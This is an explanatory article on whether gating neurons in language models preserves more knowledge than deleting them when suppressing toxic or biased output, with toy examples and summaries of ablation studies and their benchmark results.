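# Gating or deleting neurons in language models: which preserves more knowledge?

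## What is the difference between deleting a neuron and gating it?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Neuron suppression changes the model's behaviour by turning down chosen units inside it, called neurons. Researchers use it against biased or toxic output when they can trace the behaviour to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons removes them permanently, while gating suppresses them only when a detector finds the behaviour and restores them afterwards. Gating could preserve more knowledge because a neuron that contributes to a slur may also contribute to ordinary sentences, and deleting it removes both contributions. How much knowledge gating preserves in practice has to be tested, and the test requires careful definitions.

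### How a feed-forward neuron works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the hidden state, which is why researchers also call it the residual stream. Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*). A feed-forward neuron is one unit in the inner layer of such a block.

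Each neuron has a reading vector and an output vector (a term from *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026)), both fixed after training. The block multiplies the hidden state by the reading vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. A nonlinear function turns that sum into the neuron's activation. The simplest such function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The block then scales the output vector by the activation and adds the result to the hidden state.

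A toy model has a hidden state with three coordinates, currently (2, 1, 0), and a block with three neurons. The example leaves out normalisation, which real models apply to the hidden state before passing it to the neurons.

| Neuron | Reading vector | Sum | Activation | Output vector | Written back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 3) |
| B | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0, −1) | (0.5, 0, −1) |
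| C | (−1, 0, 2) | −2 | 0 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The block writes (0.5, 0, 2) in total, and the hidden state becomes (2.5, 1, 2).

The model that Geva and colleagues studied had 1,024 coordinates and 4,096 neurons in each of its 16 layers. A typical text activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons. One neuron in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Most neurons were less specific, and human annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron in the texts that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled neurons.

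*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains that in newer models such as Llama, OLMo and Gemma, each neuron has two reading vectors and its activation is the product of two numbers. One number comes from a smooth relative of ReLU and the other can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly negative. When it is, the neuron subtracts its output vector from the hidden state, and zeroing the neuron leaves in what it would have removed. Engineers call these neurons "gated", but their gate is a trained part of the neuron that operates in the unmodified model, whereas a developer adds a suppression gate from outside.

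### What the mask does

One formula covers all the designs. Let x be the text so far, a(x) the list of activations that it produces in a block, and W_down the matrix whose columns are the output vectors. The block's output is then

W_down(m(x) * a(x)),

where m(x) is the mask, a list with one number per neuron, and * multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In an untouched model every entry of the mask is 1.

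Deletion sets the entries of the chosen neurons to 0 for every x. In the example, deleting neuron A changes the hidden state from (2.5, 1, 2) to (2.5, 1, −1). Dampening sets the entry to a fixed value between 0 and 1, again for every x; a factor of 0.5 gives (2.5, 1, 0.5). Gating makes the entry depend on x, so that it falls when the detector finds the behaviour and returns to 1 otherwise.

A fully closed gate and a deletion have the same effect on that text. Suppose the unwanted behaviour was present there, and a second, harmless text produces the hidden state (1, 2, 0). Neuron A's activation is 3 again, while B and C stay at zero. The original block changes the state to (1, 2, 3), and so does the block with an open gate. With A deleted, the block writes nothing and the state stays at (1, 2, 0). With A at half strength, the state becomes (1, 2, 1.5).

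A developer can delete a neuron by editing the model's weights instead of masking the neuron's output at runtime. Setting a neuron's output to zero is equivalent to setting all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero, as Zhu, Pang and colleagues (2023) note in *Cross-Model Comparative Loss for Enhancing Neuronal Utility in Language Understanding*.

A gate can also replace an activation with a value other than zero. Researchers use "ablation" to mean replacing an activation with any fixed number, so that it no longer carries information about the input. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses zero and leaves every other neuron alone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses the neuron's average over a dataset, because zero, though simpler, can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.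 With replacement values c, the formula becomes W_down(m(x) * a(x) + (1 − m(x)) * c). The choice of value matters when comparing results, because some of the damage from zeroing may come from the unnatural value rather than the lost information.

### Reversible, conditional, graded

Reversibility, context-sensitivity and gentleness are separate choices, and existing methods combine them in different ways. Papers on gating tend to present gating as having all three and deletion as having none.

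A change to a model is reversible if someone can get the original model back. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, zeroed neurons in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, while it was running. One of their tasks tested whether the model links verbs to causes as people do. After "Gary scared Anna because…", readers expect a reason about Gary, and after "Gary feared Anna because…", they expect one about Anna. The model's preference for the expected continuation, measured as a difference in the scores it gave to two words, was 0.60. Zeroing the 50 neurons that contributed most reduced it to 0.04, while zeroing 50 random neurons left it at 0.57. The researchers could undo the change by switching off the mask. They also doubled the same neurons, equivalent to a mask entry of 2, which raised the preference to 3.47. But while the mask was on, it applied to every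 input. A runtime mask that is never switched off loses exactly as much knowledge as deletion, even though it is reversible in principle, because the formula gives the same output for every x.

A method can also weaken neurons without deleting them or making the change depend on the input. *AURA*, the method in *Whispering Experts* (2024), dampens each neuron according to how well its response separates toxic from non-toxic text. It measures this with AUROC, the probability that the neuron has a higher value on a random toxic text than on a random non-toxic one. A neuron at 0.5, which is chance, keeps its full strength, one at 0.75 keeps half, and one at 0.95 keeps a tenth. These factors are the same for every input, so a developer can multiply them into the weights and ship the result as an ordinary model. The dampening is then permanent and applies equally to harmless and toxic text.

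Only making the intervention conditional changes what happens on harmless text. A conditional gate must also be reversible, because the neuron's weights have to still be there when the gate reopens. It can be graded, shutting only partly, or it can shut completely. The bias-suppression system that Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) describe in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* is conditional, reversible and graded.

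| Design | Mask entry for a chosen neuron | Reversible | Conditional | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing in the weights | 0 for every input | Only from a saved copy | No | No |
| Runtime zeroing (Duan and colleagues) | 0 for every input | Yes | No | No |
| AURA written into the weights (*Whispering Experts*) | Fixed between 0 and 1 | Only from a saved copy or the stored factors | No | Yes |
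| Gated masking (Nadeem and colleagues) | Varies with the dialogue | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a graded, conditional gate does less damage than permanent zeroing, the reason could be that it acts only under certain conditions or that it suppresses neurons less strongly. Comparing the gate with a permanent mask of the same average strength would separate these two effects.

### Two meanings of "neuron"

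Researchers define a neuron in different ways. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, defines it as one of the intermediate dimensions of the feed-forward block, which is the unit used in the toy example. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, use the word for one component of the hidden-state vector. An earlier survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, uses a broader definition that covers the output of a single dimension of any component, so each layer of BERT base outputs 768 neurons.

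Zeroing a hidden-state coordinate differs from deleting a feed-forward neuron. In the first toy text, deleting neuron A removes A's contribution to the third coordinate but leaves B's, so the coordinate's value is −1. Zeroing the third coordinate removes the contributions of A, B and any earlier layers, and every later block that reads the coordinate gets zero.

Arora and colleagues have evidence that the difference is large. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that could reproduce its choice between singular and plural verbs when every other unit was set to its average value. Sets of feed-forward activations were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates of the block's output, which share their axes with the hidden state. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 feed-forward neurons were enough for a near-perfect match. They suggest that because the nonlinear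 function acts on each activation separately, training tends to align features with individual neurons, and that no such pressure applies to the output coordinates. Subject–verb agreement is very different from toxicity, so the sizes may not carry over. Still, the damage from masking hidden-state coordinates probably overstates the damage from masking the same number of feed-forward neurons.

### What the capability tests measure

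Studies of neuron suppression mostly report knowledge loss through one of three kinds of score, and they are not interchangeable.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. It is the closest of the three to a test of stored knowledge. But recognising an answer is easier than producing one, and a model that has lost a fact may still get the question right by elimination. The overall average can also hide a steep fall in a single subject, and the test doesn't measure whether the model still writes coherent paragraphs.

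Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, often from Wikipedia. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave each actual token. A model that assigned probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive tokens has a perplexity of 4 on them, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options each time. Perplexity is sensitive to general damage to fluency but poor at detecting lost facts, since most tokens in a text do not depend on any particular fact. If suppression makes a model 100 times less likely to produce one crucial name in a 1,000-token passage and changes nothing else, perplexity rises by about half a percent.

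Despite its name, "knowledge retention" is the least direct measure of the knowledge in a model's weights. DeepEval's *Knowledge Retention*, part of the documentation of an evaluation toolkit, gives the usual definition as the share of the assistant's turns that show no "knowledge attrition". A second language model judges this by listing the facts the user has stated and checking whether later replies forget them. A chatbot loses points if it asks again for an address it already has, but not if it has forgotten the capital of France, unless the user mentioned it. Nadeem and colleagues score their system with the same ratio and cite DeepEval for their metrics, so their figures reflect memory within a dialogue far more than knowledge in the weights.

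None of these scores was designed to test gated models. If the detector never fires on MMLU questions, the gated model is identical to the original throughout the test, so its score doesn't change. That is a real benefit, but it is easy to get when the test questions look nothing like the targeted behaviour. A much harder test of the gate is to use harmless questions close to that behaviour, such as factual questions about religion or gender for a bias detector.

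### The question in precise form

The intact model shows the unwanted behaviour on some inputs and not on others. A design's *suppression* is how much it lowers the rate of the behaviour on the first group, and its *loss* is how much it lowers a capability score on the second. To compare designs, we ask which has the smaller loss at equal suppression.

Gating and deletion need to be compared at equal suppression of toxicity, because any method can preserve knowledge by barely changing the model. A gate that closes only a tenth of the way will keep nearly all of the model's knowledge, but also nearly all of its toxicity. Gating should also be compared with the mildest permanent change that reaches the same target. If slightly dampening the neurons or deleting five of them is enough, then preserving more knowledge than the deletion of fifty is weak evidence for gating.

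With a perfect detector, the mask equals 1 on every input in the second group, so the output there is identical to the original model's and the loss is zero. A permanent mask can at best match this. But real detectors make mistakes. If the detector raises a false alarm, a gate that closes fully does as much damage as deletion would on that input. The detector can also miss an input where it should fire, and then the gate fails to suppress the behaviour. A developer can reduce misses by making the detector fire more readily, but that usually causes more false alarms. How much of its theoretical advantage a gate keeps therefore depends on how much damage suppressing the neurons does and how often the detector suppresses them when it should not.

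## How much knowledge do language models lose when neurons are ablated?

Measured losses range from undetectable to total, and the number of neurons ablated explains little of the difference. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) permanently zeroed three neurons in Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, and found no statistically detectable loss on eight benchmarks. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) zeroed three units in Gemma-7B, an older Google model, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹, a level at which a model produces gibberish.

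Most of the evidence comes from experiments on useful knowledge rather than on bias or toxicity. Researchers ablated neurons they suspected of supporting certain facts, such as facts about company headquarters, and checked which questions the model then got wrong. They hoped for a large loss on the targeted facts, but the loss on everything else matters more to a developer who wants to delete an unwanted behaviour. The effect of ablating the same number of random neurons also matters, because it shows how much damage comes from breaking any part of the network.

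### Losses that stay near the target

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, using Pythia, a family of research models. They trained simple classifiers to find single neurons whose activations indicated the type of input text, including some that fired almost exclusively on French. They then fixed one French neuron at zero for every token in each of two models. The loss on French text (the logarithm of perplexity) rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 feed-forward neurons, and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons. Text in other languages and formats was nearly unaffected. The increase in loss on French text was about 40 times smaller in the larger model, which had about 44 times as many neurons. One neuron in each of two models is far too little evidence to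 conclude that a neuron matters in proportion to its share of the network, and later results contradict that rule.

Much larger sets of neurons can also be fairly specific. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) tested three models on CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures of food, clothing and landmarks from many countries. They used half the questions to choose neurons and the other half to test the effect of zeroing them. They measured how often each neuron had a positive activation on questions about each of 25 cultures, and scored it by the gap between its top two cultures. They then zeroed the top-scoring 1% of feed-forward neurons for one culture at a time.

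In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, zeroing the neurons for a chosen culture lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on questions about that culture and 0.6 points on questions about the others. Zeroing a random 1% of neurons lowered it by 0.2 points. The model could still identify a picture of tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame and jaggery, with the random neurons zeroed, but it chose a wrong answer when the neurons for India were zeroed. The drops were similar in Pangea-7B, at 4.3 points on the chosen culture and 0.7 on the others. In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B they were only 1.4 and 0.6 points, and zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, so there was little sign of specialised neurons in that model.

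These results depended heavily on how the neurons were chosen, even when the number of neurons stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues also tried a rule that selects neurons whose firing is concentrated on few cultures, without directly comparing the top two. In LLaVA, ablating the neurons it selected lowered scores by 4.4 points on both the chosen culture and all the others, so these neurons were important but not specific to that culture.

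In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how damage spreads as more neurons are ablated. They studied 12 relations, such as that between a company and its chief executive, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model. They ranked units by how well their average output separated questions about one relation from questions about others, and zeroed the top 3,000, which is 0.36% of the units they counted in the smaller model and 0.23% in the larger one. They counted both of the numbers that are multiplied to give a feed-forward neuron's activation, as well as the coordinates of the block's output, which are not feed-forward neurons.

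Zeroing the selected units clearly lowered accuracy on most of the target relations, even for companies and people that weren't used to choose the units. Zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference. In the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on the other relations held steady until somewhere between 3,000 and 10,000 units were zeroed, then fell too. Zeroing the 50,000 units selected for company headquarters (about 6% of all units) brought accuracy on every relation close to zero.

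Zeroing the units for one relation can also damage knowledge of related facts, which these averages don't show. The 3,000 units for "father of" and the 3,000 for "mother of" had 2,053 in common, and zeroing the father units also lowered accuracy on mothers. In both models, zeroing the units for a person's sport had a large effect on questions about playing positions, but the reverse was not true. In the smaller model, however, accuracy on mothers rose when the researchers zeroed the units for any of five other relations. Each relation had only 50 test questions, so one answer changes a score by two percentage points and the smaller shifts may be noise.

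Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, tried to prevent such spillover by training against it. Working mostly with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, they trained a mask to suppress at most a few dozen facts, such as "a café is a restaurant". The training also penalised the mask for changing the model's predictions on other facts or on ordinary text, and for removing more than necessary. One version of the mask could remove individual weights from the upper half of the network. Another had to remove all the weights attached to a neuron together, with units in the attention blocks also treated as neurons.

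The table gives the average results for facts from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. Before the edits, perplexity was about 162 on the target facts, 73 on other facts and 38 on ordinary text.

| Removed | Share removed | Rise on target facts | Rise on other facts | Rise on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen weights | 1.4% | 590.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | 24.3 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
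| Chosen neurons | 4.7% | 715.9 | 22.2 | 4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | 23.8 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Removing the chosen weights came close to deleting only the target facts, but removing whole neurons did not, even though the training had explicitly penalised side effects. Compared with removing random neurons, removing the chosen ones did half as much harm to the model's predictions of ordinary text, but nearly three times as much harm to its recall of other facts. Checking only perplexity on Wikipedia would therefore have suggested that the selection had worked.

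Bayazit and colleagues also repeated the neuron search from three random starting points and removed only the neurons found in all three runs. This reduced the rise on other facts from 22.3 to 3.5, but it also reduced the rise on the target facts from 396 to 64, so much of the improvement on other facts came from weaker suppression overall.

### Losses that reach general knowledge

Deleting neurons chosen with one test can sharply lower a model's score on another. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that help models give true answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions, and offered one true and one false answer to each. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of each answer. They then selected the feed-forward and attention neurons that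 consistently favoured the true answer, and set them to zero. They also tested the effect on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a trivia quiz that they likewise turned into a choice between two answers.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | TruthfulQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6 | 63.5 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 55.2 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
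| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4 | 60.1 → 59.5 | 50.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3 | 70.2 → 62.4 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1 → 50.0 | 63.4 → 52.1 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 → 49.4 | 59.1 → 49.9 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed the TruthfulQA scores by less than 0.7 points. For TriviaQA and MMLU, Li and colleagues compare the ablated models only with the intact ones.

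They interpret the losses on the other two tests as a sign that the neurons encode truthfulness in general. OLMo-2-7B's results make that hard to accept. Its TruthfulQA score was at chance level before the ablation and barely changed, while its MMLU score fell by almost 23 points, to near the 25% expected from guessing. It seems more likely that some of the 655 neurons had a more general function, such as handling questions with four options. Li and colleagues had tuned their selection threshold by hand for each model, because a looser threshold included neurons that the model needed to follow instructions at all.

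The Llama-3.1-8B result is just as worrying for anyone planning to delete neurons. Zeroing 37 neurons, a tiny fraction of the model, lowered its scores on both TriviaQA and MMLU by more than seven points.

### Collapse

Qin and colleagues searched for the worst case. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked its internal units by how much their values changed. Then they zeroed units one at a time, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity on a short Wikipedia passage had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 units across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

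The severity of the damage varied widely between models. It took 45 zeroed units to damage Qwen2.5-32B, raising its perplexity on a larger Wikipedia sample from 7 to 101, but only three to raise Qwen2.5-72B's from 10 to about 22,400. By contrast, zeroing up to 1,000 random units in three models of about 70 billion parameters raised perplexity only gradually.

Most of the critical units were coordinates of a feed-forward block's output, not feed-forward neurons, so zeroing one removes part of the output of thousands of neurons. Qin and colleagues describe the three units in Qwen2.5-72B as three out of more than 1.1 billion neurons, but such a model has only a few million feed-forward neurons, so this share can't be compared with those in other studies.

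In a control experiment closer to ordinary neuron deletion, Qin and colleagues zeroed outputs of the two matrices that produce a neuron's activation. The activation is a product of two numbers, so setting either to zero deletes the neuron. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the ten highest-ranked units raised perplexity from 18 to 74, and zeroing the top 1,000 raised it to 307. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing the top ten raised it from 13.5 to 16.5, and zeroing the top 1,000 raised it to 498. A model whose perplexity has quadrupled is badly damaged by any practical standard, although Qin and colleagues call the effect mild, which it is compared with a perplexity in the millions.

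Deleting random neurons was usually harmless here, but not always. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, deleting ten random neurons changed perplexity by no more than 0.01. When 1,000 were deleted, under 1% of the model's feed-forward neurons, perplexity averaged 113 over 100 random draws, with a standard deviation of 191. The wide spread suggests that most draws did little damage and a few included neurons that were important to the model.

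Three of the largest models also scored exactly zero on each of seven benchmarks when their critical units were zeroed. These scores don't measure how much knowledge the models lost. One of the benchmarks was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, on which guessing would earn about 10%. A model scores zero there only if it fails to give answers in the required form. When asked for the capital of France, Llama-3.3-70B produced a string of backslashes. Its knowledge of Paris may still have been in the weights but unable to affect the output.

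If a gate's chosen set included such units, a false alarm would give the user backslashes instead of an answer until the gate reopened.

### Permanent edits that cost very little

The case for permanent deletion depends on results like those of Lazaridis and colleagues, who studied the tendency of Gemma 4 models to get stuck when writing long lists. When asked for all 88 constellations, one model gave 47 mostly correct entries and then repeated "Volans" to the end. The researchers estimated how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the repeated word, zeroed the output weights of the top candidates, and selected the sets whose deletion reduced looping in complete answers.

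The edit chosen for Gemma 4 E4B targeted three of its 430,080 feed-forward neurons, or 0.0007%. The edit to the 31-billion-parameter model zeroed 1,062 neurons in one layer, or 0.08%. On held-out prompts and random seeds, the number of answers with loops fell from 18 to 2 out of 96 in E4B and from 13 to 3 in the larger model. None of five random edits to E4B, matched for layer and number of neurons, brought its loop rate as low as the chosen edit did. In the larger model, the chosen edit beat all five matched random edits only when the model reasoned at length before answering.

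Scores on five benchmarks covering instruction-following, truthfulness, science questions and arithmetic changed by between −0.9 and +2.0 points for E4B, and by between −0.4 and +0.8 points for the 31-billion-parameter model. On three more benchmarks, which were not used to choose the edits, scores changed by +0.6 to +4.0 points for E4B and by −0.8 to +0.2 points for the larger model. None of the changes on these three was statistically distinguishable from zero. If these benchmarks captured all the knowledge lost, gating these neurons would preserve almost no more knowledge than deleting them.

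There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The researchers chose edits partly for preserving scores on the first five benchmarks. The later three benchmarks used 500 questions each, which gives a score of 80% a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a real loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. The researchers also left out MMLU, because a limit on answer length cut these models off before they answered, and none of the remaining tests covers academic knowledge as widely. Repetition may also be unusually easy to remove without losing knowledge, since the neurons that sustain a loop may have little to do with facts.

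The same approach worked badly on another model in the family, Gemma 4 26B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which every token passes through a shared feed-forward block and a few specialised ones that the model selects. Zeroing 100 neurons in the shared block lowered its score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, by up to 34 points. Lazaridis and colleagues instead switched off three of the 3,840 specialised blocks. This preserved the benchmark scores, but it reduced loops on the held-out prompts only from 9 to 6, no better than some of the random edits.

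AURA, the permanent dampening method from *Whispering Experts*, does little damage to the model because it weakens many neurons instead of deleting a few. The paper reports up to 2.2 times less toxicity with a perplexity increase of 0.72. AURA is the more relevant precedent for toxic output because it targets toxicity itself rather than a stand-in.

A permanent edit can also adjust a model's weights without acting on whole neurons. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, trained a small, permanent adjustment to the weights of Llama-3.2-1B that made the model unable to tell right from wrong answers on a chosen task, while penalising any effect on ordinary text. On one such task, working out which of two people a sentence refers to (as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to…"), the adjustment lowered accuracy by 43 points. Perplexity rose from 11.1 to 11.2, and the average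 score on 24 kinds of task fell from 0.50 to 0.49.

For comparison, they picked the ten most important components with causal tracing, a standard method for locating behaviour inside a model, and added noise to them. This lowered accuracy on the task slightly less, by 38 points, but raised perplexity to 104 and cut the average score to 0.04. Adding noise to large components is cruder than zeroing neurons, so the comparison is only weak evidence about neuron deletion. But together with the weight masks of Bayazit and colleagues, it suggests that much of the damage in ablation studies comes from removing whole units rather than from making the change permanent.

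### What predicts the size of the loss

The loss depends most on which neurons the researchers choose. Zeroing a random 1% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its score by a fifth of a point, while ablating three well-chosen units destroyed a model ten times its size. The studies also suggest that selecting neurons only by their importance to the target will pick up neurons that matter for everything. Zhao and colleagues got the least spillover relative to the effect on the target when their rule compared each neuron's preferred culture with the next-best one.

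Ablating more neurons in a given model does more damage, and the combined damage can far exceed the sum of the damage from ablating each neuron alone. Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B. Zeroing any one of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. Across their 12 relations, the smaller Llama 2 answered 103 questions correctly with 1,000 units zeroed but not with 3,000. When the researchers zeroed only the additional 2,000 units, the model failed on 25 of these questions. It still answered the other 78, so it lost those answers only when both groups were zeroed. A developer who deletes neurons in stages can therefore see little or no harm for several steps and then a great deal at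 the next.

Larger models tolerate the loss of a typical neuron better, as with the French neurons. When Liu and colleagues zeroed the units for other relations in Llama 2, most relations were damaged less in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. But size does not protect against the loss of critical units. It took three of them to break Qwen2.5 at both 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters.

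The effect of location is less clear. Qin and colleagues found their critical units mostly in the outer layers, near the model's input and output, whereas the units for relations and for truthfulness were mostly in the middle layers. Middle layers may be safer to edit, but these groups also used different selection methods and different kinds of unit, so the effect of the layer itself can't be isolated from their results.

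The value that replaces a neuron's activation can matter as much as the choice of neuron. Nearly all of these experiments replaced it with zero, but Qin and colleagues also multiplied the critical units of two models by a range of factors. The table shows the resulting perplexity.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
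| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Halving the units' values did almost no harm, but cutting them to 30% was disastrous. Flipping their sign did far less damage than zeroing them, so the models seem to depend more on the units' magnitude than on their exact value. This supports dampening units over deleting them, whether the change is permanent or gated. But the table does not show how much of an unwanted behaviour would survive at half strength, which a developer would need to know before choosing how much to dampen the units.

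### What a broad benchmark can hide

Ablating neurons can change many of a model's answers without lowering its accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues zeroed the 1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that were active most often, accuracy rose by about a point, but the model changed its answer to 17% of the questions, compared with under 5% for random neurons. The newly correct answers had roughly offset the newly wrong ones. Reporting the share of changed answers alongside accuracy would reveal this kind of damage without extra testing.

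Language models probably lose rare facts first. Liu and colleagues zeroed 3,000 units and compared the facts that survived with those that did not, counting how many documents in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, mentioned both halves of each fact. For most relations, the surviving facts were more common. The difference was statistically significant in the larger model (p = 0.03) but not in the smaller one (p = 0.11), and Dolma only approximates the text that Llama 2 learned from. If the pattern holds, a benchmark of well-known facts will underestimate the loss.

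A model's scores on short questions are also a poor guide to its long answers. Deleting neurons did not fully stop the loops in Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model that Lazaridis and colleagues edited, so they reversed the sign of one neuron and tripled the strength of another. Scores on the five main benchmarks stayed within two points of the original. But when the model had to write out closed lists, such as all the chemical elements, it included 70% of the correct entries, down from 80%. The share of answers that came to a natural end fell from 91% to 78%.

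## Why does ablating neurons tied to one behaviour affect others?

When Li, Cao and colleagues zeroed neurons linked to truthful answers in Llama-3.1-8B, the model also did worse on MMLU. Such side effects have at least three possible causes. A neuron may contribute to several unrelated concepts, the value that replaces its activation may disrupt later layers, or the unwanted behaviour may draw on knowledge that the model also needs for legitimate purposes. A gate that stays open on harmless text avoids all of this damage there. The size of that benefit depends partly on how often neurons mix unrelated concepts, which researchers disagree about sharply.

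### Neurons that serve several concepts

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of neurons in image models that fire on both poetry and dice. It also describes an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation.

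The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the theory that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept to a combination of neurons instead of a single neuron.

A toy example shows why this makes deletion risky. Two neurons, P and Q, represent three concepts. Later layers detect insults by computing P − Q, poetry by Q − P, and tax by P + Q − 1, treating negative results as zero.

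| Text about | P | Q | Later layers detect | With P deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1 | 0 | Insults | Nothing |
| Poetry | 0 | 1 | Poetry | Poetry |
| Tax | 1 | 1 | Tax | Poetry |

The scheme works as long as insults and poetry rarely occur together, because the model would treat a text containing both as one about tax. Deleting P to stop the insults also makes the model treat text about tax as poetry. A gate on P would prevent this unless its detector misclassified a tax question as an insult.

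### Damage from the replacement value

Replacing a neuron's activation with a fixed number can cause unrelated damage even if the neuron has only one use. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide this damage into the loss of information about the current text and the effect of false information that the replacement value inserts, which they call spoofing. The false information may make the model treat the text as if it were a different one, as with tax and poetry above. Or it may contradict what the remaining neurons indicate and put later layers in a state that never occurred in training and that they have not learned to handle sensibly.

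Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on half of all texts and 6 on the other half, and we measure damage as the squared difference between the original activation and its replacement. The four common replacements then cause very different amounts of damage.

| Replacement | Value used | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 26 |
| Resampled | The activation on a random text, 4 or 6 | 2 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 |
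| Optimal | The constant that does least damage, here also 5 | 1 |

None of the four replacement values depends on the current text, so all of them remove the same information. Losing that information accounts for at most 1 unit of damage, and the other 25 units from zeroing come from using zero as the replacement. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the text can do less damage than the optimal constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage is an average of theirs, which can't be lower than the lowest of them.

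The mean is optimal here only because the damage is a squared difference. Later layers of a real network respond in more complicated ways, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. They tested this on the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. So roughly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component did not come from lost information. These components are large, though, and zeroing a single neuron whose activation is already near zero on most texts should do much less damage.

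A permanent edit can fix a neuron's activation at a better constant than zero. A neuron with a constant activation adds the same vector to the hidden state at every token, so a developer can delete the neuron and add that vector to the block's output. If gating beats only permanent zeroing, part of its advantage may come from zero being a poor replacement value. The developer would still have to check that the new constant suppresses the behaviour, since a value suited to ordinary text might preserve some of the neuron's contribution to toxic output.

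### Knowledge that the behaviour shares with legitimate uses

Suppose a neuron responds only to the stereotype that women are bad drivers. A model might use the neuron to voice the stereotype, to recognise it in a comment that a moderator has asked the model to check, or to explain why it is false. Deleting the neuron could impair all three abilities, even though the neuron is not polysemantic and the replacement value is harmless.

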